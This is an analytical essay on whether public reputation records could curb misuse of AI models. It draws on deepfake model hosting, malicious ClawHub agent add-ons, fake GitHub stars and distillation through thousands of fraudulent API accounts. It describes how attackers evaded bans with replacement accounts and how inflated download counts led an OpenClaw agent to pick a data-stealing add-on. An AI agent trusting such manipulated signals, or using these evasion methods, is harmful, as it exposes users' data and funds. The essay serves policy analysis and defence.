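When an eBay seller posts a broken camera, the victim is the customer. She knows what she ordered and who sold it, and she can warn later buyers by leaving a rating. Someone harmed by the misuse of an AI model often can't do any of this. The argument for rating AI developers, deployers and API customers the way marketplaces rate sellers rests on six premises:

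- The person harmed is the one who leaves the rating.
- That person can see the harm and who caused it.
- People report honestly.
- A bad score costs the account access or custom.
- The account stays with the person who earned its record.
- Future business is worth more to that person than the misconduct.

Partial failures compound. Suppose a bad rating costs an account $1,000 in lost business, but only half of the victims can leave a rating, half of those notice the harm, and half of those report it. The expected cost of harming someone is then $125. If the offender also has an even chance of escaping the rating by opening a new account, the expected cost falls to about $63. Someone who gains $100 from each victim would lose money at $125 but make money at $63.

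### Four kinds of misuse

The premises hold for some kinds of misuse and not for others, as four examples illustrate. An add-on for an AI agent organises the user's calendar and also copies their passwords. A wellness app that runs on another company's model tells someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A hobbyist adapts an image model to produce sexual pictures of a real woman and publishes the adapted model on a hosting platform. A customer of an API platform uses its model to write messages for a bank scam.

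The table gives a rough verdict on each, and the reasons follow.

| Premise | Add-on that steals data | App that gives unsafe advice | Model for sexual images | API customer preparing fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person harmed leaves the rating | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| That person sees the harm and its source | Often too late | Often not | Rarely the source | Rarely the source |
| People report honestly | Not if the thief fakes ratings | Usually | Yes, but about picture quality | The offender won't report himself |
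| A bad score costs access or custom | Yes, if users check | Yes | It may attract users | Only if the platform acts |
| The account stays with its owner | Rarely | Usually | Not reliably | Rarely |
| Future business outweighs the misconduct | No | Usually | Rarely | No |

### Satisfied customers and absent victims

The add-on that steals data comes closest to a bad sale. The user chose it, has their passwords stolen, and can leave a one-star review. The wellness app is similar, although its advice may also hurt people who never opened it, such as a child whose parent asks it about a dose.

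The person who downloads the image model, by contrast, gets what he wanted. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models for depicting identifiable people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Most were on Civitai, a hosting platform for image models. Of 2,000 such models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that the women had agreed. Many models had labels that pointed to sexual use.

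The women depicted in these models are not customers, so they leave no ratings. Downloaders do the rating, and they presumably give the most lifelike model the highest score, much as drug buyers on darknet markets rewarded reliable dealers. Gorwa and Veale report that Civitai also let users offer "bounties", or rewards for making a model of a particular person. A creator with a good reputation for filling these requests would probably get more of them, so a working reputation system would increase the harm.

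The scammer is also a satisfied customer of the API platform. His victims deal with him, under his own identity or a false one, and never with the platform.

### Harm without a visible source

A buyer can usually see what is wrong with a camera when it arrives. Someone whose passwords have leaked may notice nothing until money disappears from their bank account weeks later, and by then they may have a dozen add-ons to suspect.

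Bad advice is also hard to recognise because people ask a wellness app about medicines when they don't know the answer, so they can give five stars to a confident mistake. Some users are also in no state to judge. Klyman made a similar point about usage policies, which hold users responsible for what they get a model to produce. He argued that this may be workable for someone who spreads self-harm material on purpose, but not for a vulnerable person who turns to the model while thinking of self-harm.

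Outsiders often see the damage but not where it came from. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself can't usually tell which model produced it or who published that model. A scam message looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Even if every platform invited complaints from the public, most victims wouldn't know which one to contact.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was an exception. People can use it on his social network, X, and in January 2026 users were asking it to undress people in photographs. Grok's own account posted the results publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of the account's images and estimated that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or nudifying. Five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. Everyone could see which company's model was responsible,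 so the episode is a rough test of whether customers punish a company for harming outsiders.

### False praise and accurate praise

Add-ons are the case most exposed to lying. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that attackers on ClawHub, a marketplace for AI agent add-ons, inflated download counts and ratings so that malicious add-ons appeared above genuine ones. Competitors could also lie by claiming that an add-on stole someone's data. A platform may need an expert to check such a claim, whereas eBay can use the tracking record to check whether a parcel arrived.

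Even if the image model's ratings accurately reflect the quality of its pictures, they don't help the woman shown in them.

### What a bad score costs

A low score hurts the publisher of an add-on or app because users can choose a different one. But a warning that an image model produces realistic nudes of a real person might attract users who want such images. A scammer who uses a model through an API needs only the platform's good opinion, and the platform loses a paying customer if it bans the scammer.

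Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that harming outsiders does little damage to a reputation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when British regulators punished companies. The regulators then normally kept an investigation secret until it was over and announced the offence and the penalty together, so investors learned everything at once. From 341 announcements between 2001 and 2011, they kept the 40 that involved listed companies and showed no sign of earlier leaks or other news that could confuse the result. They compared each share price over three days with the price predicted from movements in the wider market.

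After 26 offences against customers or investors, such as selling people unsuitable financial products, share prices fell by 2.62% on average. After 14 offences that harmed third parties, they rose by an average of 0.24%, which could easily be chance. As Armour and colleagues explained, a company's customers and investors have little reason to change how they deal with it if it has harmed only strangers. Four of those 14 companies had broken anti-money-laundering rules. A bank that moves a criminal's money serves its client well while the harm falls on other people, and an API platform with a scammer among its customers is in much the same position.

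With just 14 cases, the data can't rule out a fall of about 2% after third-party offences. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and research on pollution points the same way. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so damage to their reputations can explain little of the loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant loss of reputation on average.

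Grok's users don't seem to have punished it either. Its share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026, during the scandal, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). One analyst suspected that promotion on X was the main reason, so the scandal may not have attracted anyone, and the share might have risen further without the scandal. But any users who left in protest were too few to reverse the growth.

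Legal action was more forceful but slower. In July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). A lawsuit has an advantage over a ban because it follows the person, not the account. In November Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards to attract users, as Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which now runs Grok, replied that it had tightened its protections promptly and that it acts against offenders' accounts and notifies the police.

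Armour and colleagues concluded from their results in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers or investors. If the same pattern holds for AI, a public conduct record will need backing from a regulator, a court or a contract whenever the victims are third parties.

### What the offender gives up

A data thief who loses a ClawHub account loses almost nothing. Publishing there required only an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, and twelve accounts were behind at least 1,184 malicious add-ons. A thief could therefore replace a lost account in about a week. The thief may not lose any income either, since a free add-on earns its publisher nothing. A stolen cryptocurrency wallet, by contrast, could hold thousands of dollars. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious add-ons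 and attributed 247 of them to a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency.

People who publish image models may care a great deal about their reputation and use a separate account to protect it. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contributing to a popular project normally raises a programmer's standing. Gorwa and Veale describe a face-swapping tool there that more than 45,000 users had marked as a favourite. Some contributors used anonymous second accounts, apparently because they knew how others would use the tool. This kept the doubtful work off their good record from the start, so they had no bad record to leave behind.

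Punishing the publisher also doesn't retrieve copies of the model that people have already downloaded. After Civitai tightened its rules on depicting real people in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading AI models of celebrities in case the site removed them.

A more basic difference is that the scammer is the buyer. eBay's penalties deter sellers by threatening their income from the site, but the scammer makes his money elsewhere. A ban only makes him spend the money and effort to get another account, on the same platform or with a competitor. eBay, which has the best-known rating system, doesn't let sellers leave negative ratings for buyers, so it offers little guidance on how to discipline a customer.

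### Who else could report misuse

Users can supply part of the record, but their complaints may not reach the model's developer. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, ran on an OpenAI model, but users who reported a bad answer in 2024 reported it to Snapchat. The Center for American Progress pointed out in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) that a deployer that breaks the developer's rules has no incentive to pass such complaints on. OpenAI and Microsoft had reporting forms on their own websites, but users of other companies' apps had to search for them. The think tank wanted every app to let its users report to both the deployer and the developer.

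Victims have the strongest reason to complain, but a platform would have to establish that the harm happened and which account caused it. It would also have to deal with people who complain for other reasons. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that seems to have let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the complaint came from a government, the owner of the underlying software or someone else. Other platforms may not want to hear from victims. When an artist objected to a model on Civitai that imitated his style, the staff replied that they would hold a contest for the best imitations.

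Outside researchers can check anything public without waiting for a victim. One audit of 2,857 ClawHub add-ons found 341 malicious ones, about one in eight, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). The auditors later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Scanning the code isn't always enough. Reviewers also have to consider what an add-on claims to do, what it has permission to do and where it sends data. Hawkins and colleagues identified deepfake models from their names, labels and descriptions, without generating any pictures. That method takes little work, but it misses models that people disguise or share privately.

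Researchers can't see what customers ask an API platform to do. They can test its models themselves, but then they send some of the same requests an offender would. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from its usage rules. A conduct record could therefore count against people who look for weaknesses to report them.

The API platform sees the most, and it might notice an account that requests a thousand versions of a bank's security warning. But it doesn't see who receives them, and a company that trains bank staff to recognise scams might ask for the same thing. If the request comes through a deployer's app, the platform may know the deployer but not the user who typed it. Closer monitoring would catch more misuse, but it would also mean inspecting more of what honest customers write, and Klyman warned of privacy breaches if companies protect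 that data badly.

A platform that hosts a model for download can record who published it and how many people downloaded it, but not how they use it on their own computers.

### Access on the first day

A new seller on eBay has to win over each buyer, and new agents in Gatta and colleagues' model also start with almost no business. A new API account can start in a much stronger position, because the AI model may answer the account's first request as well as it answers later ones.

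Early in 2024 the Center for American Progress called the safety requirements for businesses that used models through an API "almost nonexistent". Six months later it reviewed the policies of six large developers and found that none had made the changes it recommended. Only Microsoft reviewed customers before letting them weaken its monitoring for abuse. Companies may have tightened their rules since then.

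A platform can limit how many requests a new account makes, but the number of requests is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the limit is 200 a day. A new business with 5,000 customers can't run its app under that limit, while a fraudster who wants 20 convincing letters to company accountants can stay well under it. The limit does more to stop crimes that need volume, such as mass spam. To hinder the fraudster, the platform would have to give new accounts a less capable model, and honest newcomers would get a worse product.

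If newcomers get full service, only the cost and trouble of registering again discourage users from replacing an account that has a bad reputation. People who download models may not have to register at all. GitHub appears to have required an account to download the face-swapping tool in 2018, but seems to have dropped the requirement the following year.

### Companies with something to lose

Reputation is most likely to work on established deployers. Suppose a company's wellness app has 10,000 subscribers paying $5 a month. Testing the chatbot's advice properly would cost $20,000, and a run of bad reviews would drive away 5% of the subscribers, losing the company $30,000 over a year. Testing therefore pays for itself if it prevents those reviews. Starting again under another name would mean giving up the subscribers, the brand and the contracts with business customers. The API platform can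 also threaten to cut off the model, which would stop the product from working.

The British share prices suggest that loss of reputation can be a strong deterrent to harming customers. Armour and colleagues estimated that, over all 40 cases, this loss was nearly nine times the fines. But it was smaller for larger companies, and most companies in the sample were in finance, where customers may be especially sensitive to dishonesty.

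Established companies may also follow the rules when developers can hardly monitor them. Klyman expected this of businesses that use downloadable models, because companies avoid legal risk. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires users to cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim over how they used the model. A company with assets has much more reason to take that clause seriously than an anonymous hobbyist does. Klyman thought usage policies were unlikely to change the average individual's behaviour very much.

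A conduct record could do some good even if it stopped no scammers. Most users don't want to cause harm, and an established deployer is more likely to harm its customers through carelessness than on purpose. A business customer could check the record for failed safety tests and unanswered complaints before signing a contract. But the record would protect outsiders less well, because a deployer can keep its customers happy while its product harms other people.

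The hobbyist with a second account, the thief with a week-old one and the scammer who needs a model for one afternoon have no brand or contracts to protect. Some offenders may not need their own accounts. The malicious add-ons on ClawHub collected API keys, the codes that identify paying customers to a platform. Someone who uses a stolen key benefits from the victim's good reputation, and the platform records any misuse against the victim.

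## Evidence from sites that host models and agent add-ons

Hosting platforms usually show visitors how many people have downloaded a model or add-on, but seldom whether its publisher has broken the rules before. This is true of Hugging Face, Civitai, and GitHub, which hosts AI models as well as other code. It is also largely true of ClawHub, the marketplace for add-ons to OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and can read files and run commands there.

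### What the public numbers count

| Site | What visitors see | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the past month, likes | Recent use, approval |
| GitHub | Stars, copies made by other programmers | Interest |
| Civitai | Downloads, upvotes, comments, tips | Use, approval of the pictures |
| ClawHub | Downloads, stars, the result of a security scan | Use, approval, signs of danger in the code |

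Most of these numbers measure popularity. A cheated buyer on eBay can lower the seller's percentage, but an unhappy downloader can't lower a download count. ClawHub's scan result can be bad, but it describes one add-on, not its publisher's history. GitHub and Hugging Face also mark some organisations as verified, which helps show who runs an account, but neither that badge nor an account's age shows how the owner has behaved.

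Hugging Face and GitHub come closest to keeping a public record of misconduct, because both publish takedown requests from outsiders. Hugging Face had published ten requests by November 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale, but it had also removed at least one model without a request.

ClawHub's bans leave even less for visitors to see. Tessl's *ClawHub moderation* reproduces staff instructions under which a ban marks the user as deleted, hides the user's add-ons and comments, and adds an entry to an internal log. This keeps visitors from looking up an offender's history, which everyone can do in Friedman and Resnick's model. Staff can also transfer a package to a new owner, and its statistics and history go with it, so the new owner starts with popularity that someone else earned.

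### Rules about uploads and rules about people

Moderators on the three older sites have mostly dealt with individual uploads. Hugging Face's first terms of service, from May 2021, let it remove anything it had "a concern" about. Since June 2023 its staff have also considered where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. They enforce the licences that developers attach to their work, too. They said they removed the model that made Xi Jinping sing because the licence of the underlying software banned political activities. The model may have been satire, but in a public conduct record its uploader would look much like someone who had uploaded malware.

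GitHub has reversed at least one removal. In October 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a popular video downloader, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest such complaints. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated security holes in Microsoft's email software. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and many objected. GitHub then consulted its users and adopted a narrower rule than it had first proposed. If every removal had immediately counted against the publisher, youtube-dl's developers would have had a bad record for a program that GitHub later accepted.

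Civitai began with almost no moderation, and its staff said they had copied its terms from a standard set. The policy it introduced in 2023 promised that a human would review new images from any model marked as depicting a real person. But uploaders decided whether to mark their own models, and people who make sexual images of others have little reason to do so. Gorwa and Veale also found that the company hesitated to remove offending users, as opposed to their models.

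ClawHub has the most explicit rules on repeat offenders. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* (2026) forbids publishers from switching accounts to evade a ban, continuing to upload material the site has removed, or inflating downloads and stars. It threatens "repeat or severe offenders" with a ban, but does not promise a warning first or specify how many offences lead to a ban. Banned users can appeal through a form, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

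The other sites' rules deal less with the person who posts the content. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* describes content restrictions that are temporary where feasible and open to appeal. Hugging Face's August 2023 list of forbidden content covers what people upload, not how often they have broken the rules.

### Models of real people

The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted show that popularity can reward harmful uploads when a site allows them. By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 of them with the tag "Celebrity". Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

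The 34,439 models earned their uploaders about $1,500 in tips altogether, or roughly four cents per model. Some uploaders may have made money elsewhere, but many probably wanted the pictures themselves or the attention.

Hawkins and colleagues also examined a smaller set of models on Civitai, built on two widely used families of image generator, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Their totals make it possible to compare models of real people with all the models in the set:

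| | Models of real people | All models examined |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion: downloads per model | 950 | 1,261 |
| Stable Diffusion: upvotes per 100 downloads | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Flux: downloads per model | 665 | 1,119 |
| Flux: upvotes per 100 downloads | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Models of real people were thus less popular than average, and fewer of their downloaders upvoted them. Some users may have disapproved of the models or wanted to keep their downloads private. Even so, the 1,884 models of real people in this set collected about 114,000 upvotes. A publisher would see only encouragement in those numbers, because the page showed no count of objections from the women depicted.

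The sites' rules seem to have made more difference. In the same set, Hugging Face, which prohibited depicting people without their consent, had 197 models of real people. Civitai prohibited only "mature or suggestive" depictions, so a model could stay up if the sample images on its page were modest. The two sites also attract different users, which probably explains part of the gap. But Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic models of children, and the researchers found none.

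They suggested banning users as well as deleting models, because a small group had made many of the models. One user had uploaded 975, but that is under 3% of the total, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one. The other 1,400 or so averaged about 23 each, so Civitai would have had to ban hundreds of people to make much difference.

Payment companies eventually did more than ratings to curb misuse. Gorwa and Veale had suggested in 2023 that outsiders could pressure such sites by making it hard for them to receive payments. In May 2025, after losing its card-payment provider, Civitai banned all models of real people, saying that prospective payment partners required it. The pressure worked because Civitai had a business to lose and could not easily replace its access to card payments. Most of its uploaders had no comparable income at risk. The ban came too late to affect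 about 15 million earlier downloads.

### Stars for sale

Popularity is a poor guide to safety even when the count is accurate, and people can buy it. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched five and a half years of GitHub activity for stars that did not come from real interest. Sellers offer these stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Some come from automated accounts, and others from real people who star each other's projects or star projects in exchange for gifts.

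The researchers looked for accounts that starred one project and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short time. They found about 6 million suspected fake stars out of 326 million. They then excluded projects that had received only a few suspected fake stars, perhaps from accounts trying to disguise their activity, which left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts. At the peak, in July 2024, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month appeared to have a fake-star campaign behind it.

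These suspicions are based on patterns, but later deletions support them. By January 2025, 90% of the suspected projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. The names of the deleted projects suggested that many were malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. In one project the researchers inspected, at least 109 of the 111 stars seemed to be fake, and the code stole cryptocurrency. Someone, presumably a victim, had posted a warning on the project's page, but warnings don't lower a project's star count.

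He et al. found that fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and later became a liability, which made them a bad investment for an honest project. AI projects were nevertheless the largest category among the harmless-looking projects still online. The later liability hardly matters to someone spreading malware, because 84% of the projects with fake stars were active for less than ten days. Amazon sellers had a similar advantage when the site took weeks to delete the reviews they had bought.

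GitHub removed a smaller share of the accounts than of the projects. About 57% of the suspected accounts were gone, which left roughly 129,000 that could star other projects. Many had been active for as long as ordinary accounts. This is a problem for ClawHub, which uses the age of a publisher's GitHub account to judge whether the publisher is trustworthy.

### ClawHub's first weeks

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who later became OpenClaw's lead security adviser, tested ClawHub's download counts when the site was new. He published an add-on that promised to help people think like Elon Musk but only displayed a message telling them they had been hacked. He then gave it 4,000 fake downloads, as 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported. He told The Stack that users see a high count and assume that popular means safe.

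Real attackers arrived at about the same time. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious add-on to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious add-ons, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. Many were disguised as tools for cryptocurrency traders or for summarising videos, and included instructions to install another program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

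The security company Koi made the campaign public on 1 February, and by 3 February OpenClaw had said it had removed the add-ons by hand. But on 5 February Antiy could still reach 60 of them from one account, with 14,285 downloads in total.

Estimates of the number of malicious add-ons differ widely, mainly because researchers counted different things:

| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious add-ons | What the figure covers |
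|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | The 2,857 add-ons then on the site |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | 314 | One account, hightower6eu |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | The site's upload history, including removed add-ons |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | A running total, as the site grew past 10,700 |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 49 | 2,556 publicly available add-ons |

Koi's count of malicious add-ons more than doubled in two weeks, but the site grew faster, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to under 8%. The low figure in *ClawdPwned* is harder to explain. Its examples include add-ons from two of the twelve accounts on Antiy's list, so its researchers had seen part of the same wave. They may have collected their sample before the mass upload on 31 January or after the clean-up, or they may have used a stricter definition of "malicious".

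Many risky add-ons are carelessly written rather than malicious. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) separates badly written add-ons, which might expose a password by accident, from those built to steal. A conduct record would need to make the same distinction to avoid punishing beginners' mistakes as if they were theft.

The number of victims is even less certain. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) put confirmed installations at 247,000 and the stolen cryptocurrency at $2.3 million. The 60 add-ons that Antiy found online averaged 238 downloads, and 1,184 add-ons with that average would have about 282,000 downloads in total. Tencent's figure is therefore possible, but those 60 had escaped the clean-up, so people had more time to download them. Some downloads may also have been fake, and people who download an add-on don't always run it.

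### What an account cost

Two of the twelve attacker accounts on Antiy's list published 1,067 of the 1,184 add-ons, about 90%. Banning those two early would have stopped most of the campaign, but the attackers could easily have replaced them, because publishing required only a GitHub account at least a week old. A user's guide on ClawHub indicates that the minimum age has since risen to 14 days. Even with that minimum, an account that published 354 add-ons in a day would have waited less than an hour per add-on.

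Even this assumes that the attackers opened the accounts themselves, as Antiy believed. Tencent described the accounts as "compromised", which suggests that the attackers had taken them over from other people. In that case the age requirement would not have delayed the attackers, and a ban would have punished the account's original owner, who was also a victim.

The campaign provides little evidence about whether ratings work, because most of the add-ons appeared at once and researchers exposed them within days, before users had much chance to report what had happened. Screening failed, because ClawHub let almost anyone publish code that would run on other people's computers, with virtually no review beforehand.

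OpenClaw then let logged-in users report add-ons and automatically hid any add-on that three different people had reported. Each user could have up to 20 open reports. Reports help only after a victim notices the theft, and three people with a grudge could hide an honest competitor's work, at least until staff looked at it.

### What got through after scanning began

Later in February, OpenClaw began sending every new add-on to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The site approved add-ons that looked harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It rescanned everything daily. OpenClaw warned that a clean result did not mean an add-on was safe.

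In March, researchers at the security company Silverfort showed that people could still fake popularity. Their *Hijacking trust* describes a test add-on for managing email, which secretly sent the user's name and computer domain to the researchers. The scan did not flag it as malicious. They then inflated its download count until it ranked first in its category. Over the next six days, users' computers ran it about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. When the researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose an add-on for email and calendars, it chose theirs and cited its high score, which depended partly on downloads. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it.

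Silverfort's test is better evidence about reputation than the January campaign because the researchers falsified the public count and then watched people install the add-on. But they did not publish an identical add-on with an accurate count, so nobody knows how many of the 3,900 runs would have happened without the false count.

Popularity was not a reliable sign that an add-on was safe, even where there was no proof of fake downloads. Rotifer's *ClawHub Top50 Scan*, from a small developer's blog, reports that 17 of ClawHub's 50 most downloaded add-ons carried a "Suspicious" label. One of them, with 311,000 downloads, had been the most popular before ClawHub stopped offering it. The label does not prove that any of the 17 did harm.

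*OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tracked 21,420 add-ons through successive versions, using the verdicts of several scanners. Most of the add-ons ever judged risky were risky from their first release. A small group started clean and turned risky later, after a median of about 57 minutes. So hardly any publishers seem to have spent months building a good reputation to exploit it, as the most trusted operators do in Gatta and colleagues' model. Publishers probably had no need to, since a new one could reach users on the first day.

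Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for what the scanners had missed between February and May and found five malicious add-ons that ClawHub had not blocked. Two stole data from Mac users, and the site's checks had given one a "Pass" and the other no verdict. A third also installed data-stealing software. Another company had exposed it in March, but in mid-May it was still available and showed a "Pass".

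The remaining two misused the agent's position as an adviser or investor. One answered questions about banks and brokers with links that earned its publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency for a new token that the operator had bought first at the lowest price. Customer ratings might help against the token scheme, because someone who loses money knows it and may say so, but a customer who gets biased advice about a bank may never find out.

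### Whether removed items return

After Unit 42 reported the five add-ons, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. It is difficult to tell from outside whether such publishers come back. The two add-ons that stole from Mac users appeared on 17 May and used the same tricks as the January campaign, but they connected to a different server and installed a different program, so they could have come from the same people or from imitators. Another server from the January campaign was still supplying malware to new add-ons more than three months after its exposure, which is stronger evidence that somebody had carried on after losing the original accounts.

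In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people uploaded copies and a reconstruction of the model behind it to GitHub. GitHub removed them, but Gorwa and Veale found several versions that still seemed to be available there in autumn 2023. The uploaders were apparently different people with no bad record to escape, so this was not a reset, and a permanent ban on the original author would not have prevented it.

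None of these studies reports how often removed items or banned publishers return. ClawHub could find out more easily than outsiders because it keeps an internal log of bans and receives the files of every new add-on. It could at least compare new files with those of add-ons it has hidden and count the exact copies that appear under another account.

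## Evidence from API platforms

An API platform can detect a returning offender more easily than ClawHub can because it receives every request, not just uploaded files. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the number of accounts it bans and described several cases in which banned users soon had new accounts.

### From detection to appeal

Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to sort requests into harmless and suspicious, and other software to look for groups of accounts that behave alike. If a classifier's confidence is high enough, it blocks the request. Human investigators study the larger operations.

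A customer whose request is blocked may keep the account. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company may warn customers, suspend them or terminate their access. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. If the company suspects abuse such as unauthorised resale, it may demand an identity check, and it bans accounts that fail. Banned customers can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form.

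Other customers can't see this record, so an offender loses access without damage to its reputation. A hospital choosing a chatbot supplier, for example, can't look up whether Anthropic has ever warned that supplier. eBay's count of defects is hidden in the same way.

### What the ban totals count

The first total below comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The rest come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 and July 2026 versions of the same page.

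| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in the latest half-year, to 11.4 million. The rise could reflect more misuse, more customers, better detection, or the same offenders going through more accounts. A business that runs 20,000 accounts and has to replace each one weekly would add 520,000 bans in six months, so 22 such businesses would produce the whole total. If Anthropic then caught the accounts twice as fast and the businesses kept replacing them, the total would double with no change in the number of offenders.

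The totals also mix different offences. A programmer banned for writing ordinary code in a country Anthropic does not serve counts the same as a scammer. In 2024 the company described its bans as enforcing the usage policy. By January 2026 the description also covered the terms of service and the rules on location, so the earliest figures may not be comparable with later ones. But the two latest versions use the same description, so a change of definition probably doesn't explain the jump between them.

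Appeals can't be used to measure how many bans were mistakes. Only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal in the latest period. Some innocent people may have given up without appealing, and an offender who can open another account in minutes has little reason to appeal.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

The most detailed evidence about replacement accounts concerns distillation, training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude and doesn't sell Claude in China.

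Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in total, with over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. They bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account in such a network, a new one took its place.

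These 24,000 accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, so losing one made almost no difference to the campaign. Replacement accounts also got full service. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still copying the old one, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's bans didn't keep out DeepSeek and the other companies distilling its models, even though distillation should be one of the easier kinds of misuse for a platform to punish. Unlike in a bank scam, the platform is the victim, so it has a strong reason to act. It can also see the whole offence, since the copying consists of requests to its own model. Anthropic eventually traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

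The counts grew during the year. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported on a letter that Anthropic had sent to US senators. It accused Alibaba's AI lab of using 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised Alibaba's total and added other companies:

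| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

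Moonshot and DeepSeek were in the February announcement, and both had far higher totals by the summer. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but bans and public accusations hadn't stopped them. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Alibaba's operation averaged about 850 exchanges per account a day at its peak, when the total was nearly 3 million a day. In Moonshot's ten-day operation, 5,380 accounts relayed almost 300,000 requests, or fewer than six per account per day. Many honest customers send more than that, so Anthropic would have had little reason to suspect any one of these accounts from its own history, and the evidence was in the pattern across accounts.

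### Other reports and the Chinese response

OpenAI described a similar problem in a February memo to a US House committee. According to Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo, OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to get around its restrictions. Taipei Times (2026) concluded from the memo that OpenAI's efforts to block copying had not eliminated it.

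Google had more success against one campaign, which used more than 100,000 prompts to try to get Google's Gemini model to reveal its full reasoning, which it normally only summarises. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Google's systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. Google also disables accounts, but this defence worked on the model's answers, so opening a new account would not necessarily have defeated it.

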